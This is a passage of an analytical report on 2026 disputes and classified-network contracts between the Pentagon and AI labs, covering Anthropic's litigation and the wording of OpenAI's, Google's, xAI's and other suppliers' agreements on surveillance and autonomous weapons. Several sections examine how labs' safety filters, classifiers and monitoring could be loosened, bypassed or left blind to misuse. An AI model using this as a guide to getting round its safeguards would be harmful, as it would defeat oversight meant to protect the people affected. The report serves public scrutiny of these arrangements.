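That does not explain why the constitutional rulings differed, since the First Amendment is the same in both courts. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that it "deemed essential", not for the company's advocacy of AI regulation. Lin found that the government had failed to show it would have acted on the refusal alone. Some of the difference arose because the courts were judging different actions. Lin was considering Trump's and Hegseth's posts attacking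 a "woke" company and its "arrogance", and bans that extended to work unrelated to the military. The appeals court was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. But both designations drew on Michael's memorandum, with its complaints about the press, so the judges also disagreed about what that document proves.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about notice. Lin found no urgency that excused the Pentagon from hearing Anthropic first. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could hear Anthropic afterward because it needed to move quickly. It added that any breach of the statute's notice rule was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected the response on June 3. This reasoning holds only if Hegseth, who was not persuaded in June, three months after a public fight, would also not have been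 persuaded in February.

### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former national security officials, including former CIA director and defense secretary Leon Panetta, supported the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

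The D.C. Circuit case was still open in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the panel's makeup gives the prediction some support. Trump appointed both judges in the majority (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*), and the full court includes other presidents' appointees.

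The California case may also continue. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. As far as is known, the two sides came closest to a settlement on March 4, when Michael wrote in an email that they were "very close."

### What a lab can still insist on

For now, a lab can keep contractual limits if it can afford to lose more than its own Pentagon contract. The 2018 law also lets the Pentagon exclude the lab's models from other companies' work for the department, which is a serious threat to a lab that reaches the military through integrators such as Palantir. After the September ruling, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.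 The exclusion still lets contractors use Claude for other customers, but a cautious company may find it cheaper to drop the product than to prove that no Pentagon project uses it.

The August ruling gives labs some protection against a campaign to destroy their other business, but less against a careful official. A future secretary who wants to exclude an American lab has little reason to use the 2010 law, which has an "adversary" requirement, when the 2018 law is available. The secretary would also know to cite the lab's refusal of a contract term and leave its public statements out of the file. Heads of other agencies have the same power over their own supply chains.

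The majority's reading, unlike Henderson's, gives no defense to a lab that states a limit openly and in good faith at the start. Accepting "any lawful use" and relying on the model's training instead would not obviously help either. That would satisfy the words of Hegseth's memorandum, but the majority called trained-in restrictions manipulation. Anthropic's two contractual limits, which it could not enforce technically, fit that description less well than the ordinary refusals that every lab builds into its models.

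## OpenAI's classified agreement of February 2026

OpenAI and the Pentagon began negotiating an agreement for classified networks on Wednesday, February 25, thezvi wrote, and signed it on Friday, February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the Pentagon had agreed to two of the company's principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". He later acknowledged that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

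In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026), Laperruque asked why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI the restrictions it had just rejected from Anthropic. Glover reported in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (2026) that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 percent within days of the deal. By March 2, OpenAI had negotiated extra wording on surveillance.

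The public has seen parts of the contract from two sources. OpenAI's blog post about the deal quoted two paragraphs of the contract on permitted uses, and OpenAI added two more sentences from it after the March talks. OpenAI chose these excerpts, and a clause elsewhere in the contract could define their terms or weaken them. The government also released a heavily redacted copy of the February 27 modification, numbered P00004, to The Intercept.

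### The general permission

The first published sentence permits "all lawful purposes" if each use is consistent with applicable law, the military's operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that none of these three conditions limits the permission much. The first repeats the word "lawful", the Pentagon decides what its operations require, and it could probably write the protocols as well. "Well-established" might prevent the Pentagon from relying on a new protocol, but the sentence doesn't name any protocol the Pentagon has to follow.

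When OpenAI announced its first Pentagon contract in June 2025, it wrote that all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies. The published 2026 clauses contain no such condition. Procurement law allowed OpenAI to keep it. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a supplier may restrict how the government uses its product, to an extent that depends on the type of contract and the negotiations.

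### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI describes its red line on weapons as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract is narrower, because it forbids using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons, and only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The second condition matters more, because few rules require human control. *All Lawful Use*, a 2026 essay by anonymous writers who consulted a national-security lawyer, found no act of Congress that specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI's contract cites the version dated January 25, 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The US government has called it a flexible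 term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation.

Suppose a commander tells a group of drones to destroy any missile launcher they find in a certain valley during the next two hours, and OpenAI's model identifies the launchers and orders each strike. If the Pentagon decides that the commander's instructions involved an appropriate level of human judgment, its policy requires no further human control, and the contract does not prohibit the attack. Anthropic's proposed restriction would have prohibited it, because Claude would be selecting targets and launching strikes by itself.

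The word "independently" leaves another gap, because a model could draw up a list of targets for an officer who approves each one after 20 seconds, and the Pentagon could say that the officer, not the model, directed the weapon. Laperruque cites Lavender, an Israeli system whose users spent less than a minute on each target it generated. One user described his contribution as "a stamp of approval". Altman's phrase "human responsibility" doesn't help much, since an officer can be responsible for a strike without having examined it.

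The same sentence covers other "high-stakes decisions", but only those that existing rules already require a human to approve. OpenAI's third red line prohibits high-stakes automated decisions, with "social credit" systems as its example. If no law or policy requires a human to approve citizens' individual scores, the published clause would not stop a model from assigning those scores.

The weapons paragraph ends with the directive's requirement that the military rigorously verify and test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under realistic conditions before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read this as describing current policy without creating a new duty. OpenAI could answer that the words "must undergo" create a duty once they appear in a contract, although the Pentagon would still run the tests and judge the results.

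OpenAI relies at least as much on where the model runs. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs "edge deployment", meaning a model on the weapon itself, whereas its contract covers only the cloud. The cloud-only limit rules out weapons that have to keep working after an enemy jams their communications. But *All Lawful Use* points out that a model in the cloud can steer a drone over a data link, just as a human pilot does. An unnamed source told The Verge, in remarks that Glover summarized, that much of the work of finding and tracking a target already takes place in the cloud.

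### Intelligence work

The second published paragraph requires the Pentagon to follow a list of legal authorities when it handles "private information" in intelligence activities. The list includes the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and often requires a warrant. It also includes the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which generally requires a special court's approval for wiretapping inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The published clause gets the act's name slightly wrong. Section 702, a later addition to FISA, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, including their communications with Americans. Executive Order 12333, also on the list, governs much of the intelligence work that FISA does not cover. The list also includes the National Security Act of 1947 and Pentagon directives that require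 a defined foreign intelligence purpose.

The Pentagon has to obey these authorities with or without a contract. Citing them gives OpenAI grounds to complain under the contract if the Pentagon violates them, but adds no new prohibitions. These authorities have also permitted surveillance on a very large scale. Laperruque notes that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one section of FISA, and that programs under the executive order gathered data on millions of people.

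The next sentence appears to go further by banning "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of "U.S. persons", a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents, but it adds "as consistent with these authorities". Almost any rule is a constraint, so a unit could have a model read the messages of five million Americans and call the monitoring constrained if analysts had to record a reason for each search. Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that such wording is "not a complete prohibition". She thinks it also means the company's leaders would not be lying to employees if the Pentagon made some legal use of the model without their knowledge.

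The paragraph's last sentence bans use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other applicable law, so it too adds no restriction beyond existing law.

The largest gap was commercial data, the records of people's locations, purchases and browsing that brokers sell. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group where Laperruque also works, told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy such data and have AI analyze it. Anthropic had argued much the same. The original clause mentioned only "private information", which did not prevent the use of data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

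### The surveillance wording of March 2

The first added sentence bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

If the Pentagon applies this in good faith, it is a real improvement. In comments that thezvi reproduced, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, wrote that a ban on using commercial datasets for intelligence purposes would go beyond current law. His concession carries some weight because he is critical of the deal and co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

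He then imagined how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around the text. FISA, which the sentence cites, uses "surveillance" as a technical term for acquiring communications. The lawyer could therefore argue that searching a database the Pentagon has already bought is analysis rather than surveillance. Laperruque confirms that the government has long argued, similarly, that collecting communications is surveillance but searching them later for a particular American is not.

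"Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to avoid. If an officer asked the model to map where a named journalist slept every night in March, using purchased phone-location records, that would be deliberate tracking of one person by any ordinary meaning, and the added wording very probably forbids it. In Carson's own, more difficult example, an analyst asks once who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. The search names nobody in advance and doesn't continue over time, so the hostile lawyer would call it neither tracking nor monitoring, though most people would call it surveillance. A model could run thousands of such searches in a day.

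The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" raise the problem of incidental collection, in which an agency looking for foreigners' data also collects Americans' data. US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculated that if 1 percent of those users were American, the military would have obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans while arguably tracking none of them deliberately. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that the government has for years described mass surveillance of Americans as incidental.

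There is a reasonable case for some such qualifier, because a model that reads foreign intelligence will come across Americans, and without the qualifier any chance appearance of one might be a breach. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, suggests alternatives in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or require set procedures whenever such results appear. Without one or the other, she warns, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". She also thinks the opening words "consistent with applicable laws" leave the Pentagon to interpret the restriction.

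A user on X asked whether OpenAI's contract would let the Pentagon acquire or analyze commercially available data at scale. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, answered that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept showed that government documents contradict her. A declassified 2022 intelligence report describes such collection by agencies including the Defense Department, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Senator Ron Wyden that its lawyers approved its purchases of Americans' location data.

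This error matters because relying on "lawful" use makes sense only if the law forbids what worries you. Thezvi also reported, partly from private sources, that in its last talks with Anthropic the Pentagon had insisted on analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. If so, the Pentagon either dropped that demand within three days or reads the new sentences more narrowly than OpenAI does.

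OpenAI also announced on March 2 that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. The company quoted no contract language for this, and Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Serving those agencies would take "a new agreement" according to OpenAI's blog post, but only "a follow-on modification" to the existing one according to Altman's post on X, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

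An exclusion would still be valuable because those agencies carry out so much of the government's surveillance. But Laperruque asks what would stop them from having another part of the Pentagon run a task for them, or from using the system in a joint task force. The exclusion also would not necessarily apply to OpenAI's other military contracts. Independent journalist Jack Poulson has reported on one with US Cyber Command, which has long shared its commander with the NSA.

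### Whether the contract fixes today's law

The Pentagon can rewrite its directives, and Congress can change the statutes. OpenAI maintains that such changes would not affect the contract, because it refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". Mulligan wrote that OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that a court would read the phrase to mean the law at the time of use. They rely on *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a Supreme Court case about savings institutions whose contracts required them to follow all applicable statutes and regulations. On their reading, the Court took this requirement to include new laws as Congress passed them. Parties can keep the law of a certain date by writing a "freezing clause", which is found mainly in international investment agreements, but OpenAI's published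 text doesn't include one.

Their other main argument, that the government cannot contract away its power to legislate, is less persuasive. They cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which a couple lost their lifetime rail passes after Congress banned free passes. That case shows a contract cannot preserve something a new law forbids. OpenAI has the opposite concern, that a new law or policy might allow something today's rules forbid. A customer can promise to use a product more narrowly than the law permits, and keeping that promise would not stop Congress from legislating. In *Winstar*, the government even owed damages after new legislation broke its promises to the institutions.

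The Pentagon could have bound itself to today's standards, but the published wording mostly doesn't do that. OpenAI's best evidence that it does is the date attached to Directive 3000.09, which may preserve the 2023 testing requirement. The limit on directing weapons has no date and applies only where policy "requires" human control, so if the Pentagon dropped such a requirement, the limit would shrink too. The years attached to the surveillance laws are part of their names. "FISA Act of 1978" doesn't mean the law as written in 1978, 30 years before section 702 was added.

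Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended would help mainly if the Pentagon intended the same thing, and OpenAI has published nothing from the Pentagon confirming that it did. Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department attorney, offered The Intercept two explanations for the mismatch: OpenAI may have known that its red lines were weak and wanted them for publicity, or the two parties may understand their contract differently.

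Freezing the text of a law also would not stop the government from reinterpreting it. Laperruque points to secret memos in which the Justice Department declared dragnet surveillance legal after the attacks of September 2001. Officials treated the memos as the law for years before the department withdrew them. The executive branch has also never published its reasons for thinking that commercial data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and no independent court has ruled on them.

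### The safeguards OpenAI says it keeps

Mulligan argues more broadly that the critics put too much weight on contract clauses. In a post quoted by Glover, she wrote that technical controls are "often more reliable" and that the contract gives OpenAI control over the models and the safety stack it deploys. Most of what the public knows about those controls comes from OpenAI's descriptions.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's description | Contract wording quoted in public |
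|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | No models on edge devices | Two words, "cloud networks", in SiliconANGLE's report |
| Safety stack | OpenAI has "full discretion" over it | None |
| Classifiers | OpenAI runs and updates them, and can verify that users respect its red lines | None |
| Safety training | No "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models | A heading on refining "OpenAI Mission Models", with the text blacked out |
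| Cleared staff | Engineers help the government, with safety researchers "in the loop" | A clause on embedded engineers |
| Termination | OpenAI could end the contract after a breach | None |

Technical control could matter more than any of the published clauses, because a classifier can block a prompt without OpenAI first having to win a legal argument. In a separate law paper, Tillipman (2026) concluded that OpenAI's control of the cloud deployment and safety stack might restrict the military more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted. The August court findings on Claude Gov also support part of OpenAI's comparison, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms there.

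A classifier can only assess the information it receives, though. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of device numbers and coordinates and asks which devices spent the night near a certain address. The request doesn't show whether a broker sold the data, whether the devices' owners are American, or whether a court approved the search. Without that information from the Pentagon, OpenAI could enforce the surveillance limit only by blocking many legitimate searches as well.

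It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful request. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if the safety stack stops something that "all lawful purposes" permits. *All Lawful Use* reports that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, has suggested that the safeguards can block some lawful uses. The paper says this is the only way the red lines could work, and calls it strange that OpenAI had not published the provision guaranteeing it this power.

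Mulligan answers that the Pentagon never objected to technical limits. She describes its position as "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want", as long as OpenAI did not use its policies to govern operations. Her account is plausible for the February talks and consistent with the public ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. It fits less well with the Pentagon's earlier request for "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI told The Intercept it had rejected.

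Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memorandum, which called for models free from usage policy constraints, can reasonably be read to cover technical limits too. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

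The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes OpenAI's account more puzzling. Michael justified the supply-chain risk designation partly by the fear that Anthropic could change Claude's behavior during an operation. The district court found that Anthropic could not do this. Yet OpenAI advertises that it can update its classifiers on a running system, and a bad update could block requests during a battle. Either the Pentagon accepted a power for OpenAI that it considered intolerable for Anthropic, or OpenAI has less power than its blog post implies, perhaps because the military must approve each update.

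### What the released modification adds

The modification of February 27 confirms one part of OpenAI's description, that engineers are embedded with the military. According to the text quoted by The Intercept, they may go to "service components, and theatre components" as well as combatant commands. They might notice misuse there, but the quoted wording gives them no power to inspect records or stop an operation. The lawyer consulted for *All Lawful Use* was very skeptical that the Pentagon would keep OpenAI staff meaningfully informed and involved in sensitive work. The Pentagon's size is also a problem, because it has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees.

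The safety researchers OpenAI mentions are a different group, and no contract language about them is public. "In the loop" could mean that they see prompts as they arrive or that they receive a summary every three months.

The blacked-out "System Oversight" section could support OpenAI's account or undermine it, and its heading fits either case equally well. The section might let the company read logs, investigate alerts and suspend users, or it might have the Pentagon oversee the system and require OpenAI to ask permission to change it.

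OpenAI's statement that it supplies no models without safety training can be consistent with the redacted task on "Mission Models". A lab can train a model to refuse help with biological weapons and also train it to answer questions about airstrikes that the public version declines. Outsiders cannot tell from the term "safety-trained" which refusals remain.

### Ending the contract

OpenAI wrote that, "as with any contract", it could terminate this one if the government broke the terms. However, Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal procurement contract, a company that disagrees with the government generally has to keep performing and seek money afterward. The usual disputes law does not apply to "other transaction" agreements such as OpenAI's, so whether and how OpenAI can terminate its agreement depends on what the two sides negotiated.

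Even a broad right to terminate the agreement would do little about a single misuse. OpenAI would first have to discover the misuse, and by then the strike or search would be over. It would then have to withdraw the whole system from the military because of one unit's conduct, and risk the treatment Anthropic received. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until a replacement was available.

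### The record since March

Thezvi wrote in early March that OpenAI's models were not yet ready for classified networks. By September, The Intercept described tools based on the four labs' prototypes as deployed across those networks. There is no public information on whether, or how often, OpenAI's classifiers have blocked a military request there.

In September, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. He listed them without the qualifiers in the published clauses, so the red line on use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" again appeared to be an unconditional ban.

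The surveillance wording is the least well documented. The released modification is dated February 27, three days before OpenAI announced the two added sentences, and on March 3 Axios reported that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision. OpenAI presents the sentences as part of its agreement, but no signed modification containing them appears to be public.

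## Google's classified agreement and those of xAI and other suppliers

Google signed its agreement for classified networks on April 27, 2026, two months after OpenAI signed its own, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It amended a November contract that covered unclassified work. Neither side appears to have published the text. The publicly known clauses come from The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify that report at the time, according to The Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*.

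Other sources have since confirmed parts of The Information's report. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg, and Google confirmed that it had amended the contract. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) cites another source who confirmed the "all lawful use" standard. The exact wording on surveillance, weapons and filters still comes only from The Information, though Google's public statement about surveillance and weapons uses almost the same words.

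### "Any lawful government purpose"

Google's classified agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Google had reportedly already accepted a similar clause for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal. But the clause matters more on classified systems, where the military does its most sensitive intelligence work, develops weapons and runs battlefield operations.

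Google also told Bloomberg that the amendment gives the Pentagon access through an API, which may matter as much as the permission. An API lets a contractor build Gemini into other software, such as a program that feeds it intercepted messages and passes its answers to another program, without a person typing each question and reading each answer. Whoever writes such software normally also writes the system instructions, so the Pentagon could give Gemini a different role in each application without asking Google.

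### What "should not" means in a contract

Under the contract language that The Information published, the system also "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, thinks this has no legal weight. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* quotes his view that the wording means such use would be unwelcome, but that the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead.

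A prohibition gives the supplier more recourse after misuse than "should not" or "not intended for" does. Suppose a military unit used Gemini to profile two million Americans from purchased location records, and Google found out. If the contract said the Pentagon "shall not" do this, Google could allege a breach and seek whatever remedy the contract allows, perhaps termination. If it said "should not", the Pentagon could answer that it had considered Google's preference and decided otherwise. "Not intended for" is weaker still, because it describes only what the maker intended.

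A judge can sometimes read "should" as a command if the rest of the contract supports that reading. The rest of Google's agreement weighs against it, because the agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google could still argue that this sentence doesn't cover an unlawful decision, but it would have to learn of the decision and then persuade someone that the government's lawyers were wrong.

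The phrase "without appropriate human oversight" weakens the sentence further. It might apply only to autonomous weapons, or also to mass surveillance. If it covers both, Google has no stated objection to mass surveillance of Americans as long as officials supervise it appropriately. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center pointed out that even for weapons, appropriate oversight need not include a human step between identifying a target and giving the order to fire.

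OpenAI obtained firmer wording than Google. Its contract says the system "will not be used" to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where existing rules already require human control, so the two contracts may differ little on weapons in practice. They differ more on surveillance. Bullock said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's contains no such guarantee. He cautioned that OpenAI has published only part of its contract and that other clauses may undermine the guarantee. On the available evidence, Google's agreement is "strictly weaker", according to research professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

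The sentence may still be useful to Google, although it doesn't give the company a way to stop any use of the model. If Gemini mistook an ambulance for a missile launcher, Google could point out that it had never offered the model for that purpose. The sentence might also make a Pentagon lawyer hesitate when reviewing a new program.

### The duty to help change the filters

Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to the text quoted in Schoon's *Google's updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for 'any lawful government purpose'*. This is the clearest customization term in any of the reported classified agreements. Suppliers can usually refuse such requests. Microsoft customers, for example, have to apply to get the filters turned off, and Microsoft can say no. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack.

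The extent of this duty is uncertain. In Google's ordinary service for developers, "safety settings" are thresholds that determine how readily filters block content in categories such as harassment or dangerous material. If the contract uses the phrase in that sense, Google has agreed only to help adjust those thresholds. Bullock reads the duty more broadly, telling Nolan that Google must remove any technical safeguard within the models that blocks a lawful use the government wants.

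Suppose an officer asks Gemini how much explosive it would take to destroy a bridge, and a filter blocks the question as dangerous. Google loosens the filter at the Pentagon's request, but the model still declines to answer because of its training. On the narrow reading, Google has met its obligation, while on Bullock's it would have to retrain the model or supply a different one. The quoted words fit the narrow reading better, since a model's training is neither a setting nor a filter and "assist" is a weaker verb than "remove". But the quote is only a fragment, and the 2025 agreement already provided for refining the models, so the Pentagon may have another way to ask for retraining.

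There are good reasons for a clause like this. Filters built for the public flag violence, and military documents are full of it. A commander should not have to wait for a company to decide whether an artillery manual is acceptable. But the reported wording is troubling because it doesn't keep any subject, such as making biological weapons, blocked for all users, or require testing the model after a change. Such terms may exist elsewhere in the contract, in which case Google could have eased much of the criticism by publishing them.

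The clause may also protect Google from what happened to Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit later counted the restrictions trained into Claude against Anthropic. It is harder to accuse a lab of withholding functions from the Pentagon if the lab has promised to help loosen restrictions on request.

The reported terms don't cover monitoring. The public doesn't know whether Google can read any prompts on classified networks, who receives the filters' alerts, or whether Google has employees with security clearances there.

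### Google's defense and the opposition among its staff

Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies that provide AI for national security, and that it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. It did not claim a contractual right to enforce that consensus. Its spokesperson would not discuss which safeguards the company had sought, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top AI companies agree to work with Pentagon on secret data* (2026), a Washington Post story.

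Nolan describes two further arguments Google could make: its rivals had accepted similar language, and refusing could bring serious legal and business risks. The second argument is strong, given what happened to Anthropic. It explains why Google accepted the permission, but not why it also accepted a duty to help with the filters. OpenAI, negotiating under the same threat, says it avoided that duty.

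In a letter delivered the day Google signed the deal, more than 600 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject it. They came from Google DeepMind, the cloud division and other units, and included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*. Their central argument, as summarized by The Next Web, was that Google could not see or limit how the military uses its tools on networks cut off from the internet. The employees concluded that only refusing all classified work could guarantee that Google would not become associated with harm.

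The letter's premise is largely sound, as Anthropic's experience with Claude Gov shows. Its conclusion goes further than most suppliers would accept, because it also rules out translation, logistics and the defense of military networks. A lab could instead demand that its own cleared staff read a sample of the traffic, or that an independent inspector do so and report violations. A supporter of the letter might fairly reply that Google had not publicly described any such arrangement.

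Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly announced it internally. He considered current models too slow and too large to run on a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for later models.

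The protest did not change the contract. In 2018, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, and Google let that contract lapse. The 2026 letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, but management told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier revolt. Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026) reported that a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that two DeepMind researchers left in October.

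Earlier in the year, on February 11, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million military prize contest for technology that turns spoken commands into digital instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. The company cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that it withdrew after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

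The two decisions are compatible, but they show how little control Google keeps over Gemini. Leaving the contest determined what Google's own engineers would build, but under the April amendment a contractor could presumably connect Gemini to the same kind of drone software through the API, as long as the use was lawful. Google's ethics reviewers would have no say in that use and might never learn of it.

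### What is public about xAI's terms

xAI agreed to classified work two months before Google. A defense official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) that the company had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The report appeared on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, so the Pentagon went into that meeting with at least one replacement under contract, although its officials admitted that removing Claude would be very difficult.

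Almost nothing else about the agreement is public. The "all lawful use" standard comes from press reports, and xAI did not respond to Axios' request for comment. No contract text appears to be available on whether xAI must change Grok's filters, whether it can see how the military uses the model, or what would let it end the agreement. It is also unclear whether the contract contains sentences on surveillance and weapons like those Google and OpenAI obtained.

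One hint of customization comes from the unclassified side, where The Blaze, reporting on the plan to add Grok to GenAI.mil, quoted a promise that xAI would supply "a family of government-optimized foundation models". "Optimized" could refer to speed, knowledge of military terms or fewer refusals. The Pentagon had aimed to add Grok to the portal in early 2026 but did not announce its arrival until August 31, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

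xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 did not address military use either, so outsiders cannot infer the company's limits on it from a contract or a policy.

### The agreements announced on May 1

The Department of War's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. They are to deploy their technology "for lawful operational use" at Impact Level 6, the department's category for networks with secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for its most highly classified systems. The announcement contains no terms on safeguards, model changes or monitoring.

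The Pentagon's announcement overstates how far the talks had come. Officials wrote that the Pentagon had "entered into agreements" with all eight companies, but a spokesperson said only some were on contract and others were still settling details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon did not announce when the models would be available or what it would pay. OpenAI said its agreement was the same one it had announced earlier in the year, and its tools were not yet running on classified networks.

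Two news reports describe contract language without naming the company involved. In the portion that the Washington Post saw, the Pentagon agrees to follow a Biden-era policy on human oversight of weapons, presumably Directive 3000.09, and laws that protect Americans from "unlawful or unauthorized domestic surveillance". Those rules already bind the Pentagon. *US Military Reaches Deals With 7 Tech Companies to Use Their AI*, an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek, describes one company's agreement, citing an unnamed person. Under that agreement, there should be human oversight of any mission in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and use must be consistent with constitutional rights. "Any mission" is broader than weapons and could include a cyber operation. But the Associated Press paraphrased the clause, so it's unclear whether the contract says "should" or "must".

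Nvidia's reported terms are the most permissive. *Tech firms including Microsoft & Amazon hand Pentagon more control over AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint, cites a person familiar with the agreement who said Nvidia agreed not to impose any usage policy or model license that would restrict the Pentagon beyond what US law and the Constitution require. The person said the terms also allow use in developing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's use must respect Americans' civil liberties under the law, but the person described no clear mechanism for monitoring or evaluating that use. All of this comes from one anonymous source, and Nvidia did not immediately comment.

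The source also said that Nvidia had promised "full and effective use of their capabilities in support of Department missions". The Pentagon's announcement uses the same words to describe what the Pentagon expects of American AI developers generally. The Pentagon may therefore have offered several companies the same text, though the source may equally have taken the phrase from the announcement.

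Microsoft and Amazon had worked on classified systems for years, and the Associated Press could not establish whether the agreements changed much for them. Both companies have rules for customers, and Microsoft's ban any use that can "inflict harm". Neither has disclosed whether "lawful operational use" now overrides those rules, or whether it also affects the rules of other labs whose models they host. Microsoft declined to comment. Amazon said it looked forward to supporting the Pentagon's modernization. Oracle said its approach would let the Pentagon "build, deploy, and scale any model" while keeping control of its data, which sounds more like a provider of computing infrastructure than a lab with safeguards to protect.

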